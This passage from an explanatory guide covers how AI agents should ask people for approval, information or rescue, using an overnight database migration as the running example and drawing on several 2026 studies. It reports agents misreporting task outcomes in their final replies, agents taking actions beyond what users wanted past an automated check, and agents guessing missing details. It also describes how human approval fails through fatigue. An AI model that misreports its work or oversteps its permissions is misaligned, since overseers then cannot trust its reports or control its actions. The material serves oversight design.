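The controller calculates the deadline by working back from six o'clock. If adding the space takes 15 minutes and the remaining work takes 90, an answer after 04:15 comes too late. The 1 GB figure also comes from a calculation. If the first 80,000 rows took up 800 MB, the other 40,000 need about 400 MB, and the night's new orders need some room too. Option C is there because four people who tested Magentic-UI wanted an alternative to accepting or rejecting what the system proposed.

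The facts in the note should come from the gate and the logs rather than from the agent's account of its work. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users phrased 74 web tasks in their own words and gave them to nine models. In runs that scored lower than the same task with its original instruction, the agent's final reply misreported the outcome in 45% of information tasks and 26% of tasks that changed something on a site. When site-changing tasks failed, the simulated users judged 56% of them complete from the agent's account alone, but 27% after seeing what had changed on the site. Some of these failures were stops that the user had requested, so the 56% figure overstates how many users the replies misled.

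### Three reasons to involve a person

The disk problem is a request for rescue. An agent may also need a person's approval or a piece of information, and each reason calls for a different trigger:

| Reason | Example from the order-table job | What triggers the request | What the person supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of an irreversible action | Deleting the old table | The type of action | Permission |
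| Information only the user has | Whether 03/04 means 3 April or 4 March | A gap that the data and instructions can't fill | A fact or a preference |
| Rescue from a stall | The disk is full | The stall counter or a refused permission | A repair, or a decision to stop |

When deciding whether to ask a person for information or rescue, the controller can weigh the burden of asking against the agent's chance of success, as in the previous section. Whether approval is required should depend only on the action. An executor that wrongly believes the copy is complete may be very confident, and a rule that waived approval above 99% confidence would let it proceed.

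An agent may also be confident that an action is useful without having permission to take it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model-based check that reviews the coding agent's actions in place of the user. The check let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

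In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system always asks for approval before uploading a file, but never before scrolling a page. A click may or may not be reversible, so a judge decides whether it needs approval. The shop has few enough commands to do without the "maybe" label. It can label the switch and the deletion "always" and a row count "never".

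### Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI adapts Magentic-One, the system with the stall counter, and treats the user as another member of the team. The Orchestrator asks the user about unclear requests, then writes a plan in plain language, which the user can edit and must accept before anything runs. During execution, the Orchestrator keeps a progress ledger that records whether the current step is complete and whether the plan needs to change. Magentic-One replans by itself, but Magentic-UI needs the user's approval for the new plan.

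That rule would stop the shop's migration at the first replan if the engineer were asleep. The shop could let the planner change how rows are copied if the verifier approves, and require the engineer's approval only for changes to the switch or the conditions for it.

The Orchestrator decides when to ask for help based on a written description of the user, which includes an instruction to try the other agents first. Mozannar and colleagues settled on the wording through informal use of the system, because they had no data on when best to interrupt someone.

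They then tested the system with simulated users on 162 questions from GAIA, with GPT-4o running the agents:

| Who helped | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | None |
| A simulated user running on a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| A simulated user with a human-written solution plan | 51.9% | 10% |

Well-timed questions account for only part of the gain of over 21 points, because the simulated user also commented on the plan before the work began and the system relied on that user for the final answer in 18% of tasks. The shop's engineer also wouldn't have a written solution to a full disk. The result shows that a knowledgeable helper can add a lot with few interruptions, but not how much each kind of help contributed.

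Twelve people also used Magentic-UI for an hour each, with three tasks running at once. They gave it 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, though only five said they would like to use it often. They liked editing the plan and wanted to approve payments, but six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart.

People's approval of the system is weak evidence that they caught its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people working with the system got 16 of 31 completed attempts at three tasks wrong. One task was to compare the prices of aquarium tickets. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

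### How often agents ask and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

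Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. A model sorted the most common reasons for each:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
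| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In about one in six interruptions, then, the user did the job of a stall detector, which nobody does for the shop at night. The data come from one company's product and can't show whether the agent asked at the right moments or how often it should have asked but didn't.

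### Do agents ask for what they need?

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this by removing information from 300 software and database tasks. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two instructions that contradicted each other. The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions that addressed one of the gaps. These are the shares of tasks that models solved in at least one of three attempts:

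| Model | Database tasks: all information given | Database tasks: agent must ask | Software tasks: all information given | Software tasks: agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The scoring makes the drop look especially steep, because an agent that misses one gap out of four fails the whole task. A fairer measure is the share of gaps the agents asked about, which ranged from 14% to 61% on database tasks and from 24% to 36% on software tasks.

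Asking about everything doesn't solve the problem. Trinh and colleagues score agents by combining the share of gaps resolved with the share of questions that were relevant, using the same F1 formula as for code reviews. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a version of this score improved both its questions and its results, including on the type of task it hadn't trained on.

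Newer models still ask too little. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 130 phone tasks with details left out. The agent could infer some details from the user's history but had to ask for others, such as the number of people for a restaurant booking. Claude Opus 5 did best, but obtained only 44% of the details it had to ask for. In failed runs by two other models, the agent sometimes recognised that a detail was missing but guessed it anyway, and sometimes left the app's default value in place.

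A correct result can hide such a guess. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 successful runs on tasks with ambiguous requests and found that in 69 of them, the agent had picked an item while at least two interpretations were still possible. If the shop's executor guessed that 03/04 meant 3 April and happened to be right in rehearsal, the engineer would learn nothing about the risk. The rehearsal should therefore include dates for which the obvious guess is wrong.

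### People who approve without reading

The main objection to all these requests is that a person who gets too many stops reading them. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts are probably for safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users approve them without reading.

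The same announcement describes an experiment that provides stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic published the result to promote an automatic replacement for the prompts. Even so, a fall that large within a session is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

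Other studies also found high approval rates for bad actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, depending on how the system chose which actions to ask about. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies the user's review as a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of those, the system had approved actions automatically, often because the user wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

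People also miss mistakes when they get few requests and have time to look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions, but participants fixed the fault in just 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

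A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task just before had failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the shop's engineer could be less alert to a hidden fault after a few uneventful approvals.

### Fewer requests, sent together

The simplest response is to ask people less often. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of agent traffic appeared irreversible, so an agent that asks for approval only for those would rarely interrupt anyone. Permissions and automatic checks can cover the rest. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands its testers saw, and Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats in its similar mode lead to an interruption. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems,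 and the shop's switch is such a change.

An agent can also batch its requests, for example by asking a person to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of permission prompts. That suggests they read plans more carefully, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

Questions are harder to batch. Ning and colleagues added a phase before the work in which the agent looked for missing details and asked about them. With this phase, Claude Sonnet 5 obtained 85% of the necessary details, up from 26%, and its task success rose from 39% to 54%. But only 43% of its questions were necessary, down from 60%.

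Requiring the agent to ask a question doesn't work as well. When Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its score on the simulated users' requests fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. Across all nine models in the main test, only 24% of the questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Most of the lost points came from mistakes on requirements that the agent had already heard and acted on, which another question can't fix.

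Questions asked before the work starts will miss problems that only appear during it. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions that covered 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. The shop's agent should therefore inspect the old table in the afternoon before it asks anything. It could then ask in one message about the ambiguous dates, the limit on the pause and who can add disk space. If new questions arise at night, the controller can hold them until one blocks the work.

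### Better evidence in each request

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a prompt such as "Allow this action?" with no context leaves the user guessing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether the user can undo the action. Both suggestions are sensible, but improving what the user sees in each request has a weaker record than reducing the number of requests.

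Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve people used it and the ordinary Magentic-UI display to judge whether the agent's answers were right. Their accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, not a meaningful difference in such a small study. With the new display, they found errors faster, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed. In an earlier test, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

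For the switch to the new table, the shop should give the engineer evidence to verify rather than a list of passed checks. The request could include a query the engineer can run independently to list every order that is missing from the new table or recorded differently there. The shop should also explain that once customers have placed orders in the new table, switching back requires copying those orders to the old one.

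The engineer also needs time. Dissanayake's participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The shop could therefore request approval for the switch in the afternoon, on condition that the s5 comparison passes. The controller would enforce that condition at night, and the approval would lapse if the planner changed the switch or the comparison. Deleting the old table can wait for a separate request a few days later.

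### When nobody answers

Claude Code hands control back to the user after its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. When it runs from a script, there is nobody to ask, so it ends the process. This default is reasonable for a coding task, but during step s4 it would leave the shop's ordering paused. The controller has to reopen ordering before the process ends, and a separate program should reopen it if the controller fails.

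What happens next depends on the reason for the request:

- **Approval:** the agent doesn't take the action. Silence never counts as a yes.
- **Information:** the agent continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can copy the other orders and set aside those with ambiguous dates, but it can't switch databases until somebody has settled them.
- **Rescue:** the controller tries a second person, then ends the run at the deadline in the note.

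The shop should decide in advance whom to contact. The controller could message the engineer at 01:50, phone them at 02:00 and phone a colleague at 02:20. If nobody has replied by 04:15, the controller withdraws the executor's write access, saves the final state and records why the run ended. The 80,000 copied rows can stay in the new table for the next attempt, but it would have to check them again for orders that customers had changed.

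If a reply arrives at five o'clock, there is too little time to finish the remaining work before six, so the controller should reject "A" and report that the run has ended. Otherwise, a half-awake engineer could restart a migration that would have to stop again before reaching the switch.
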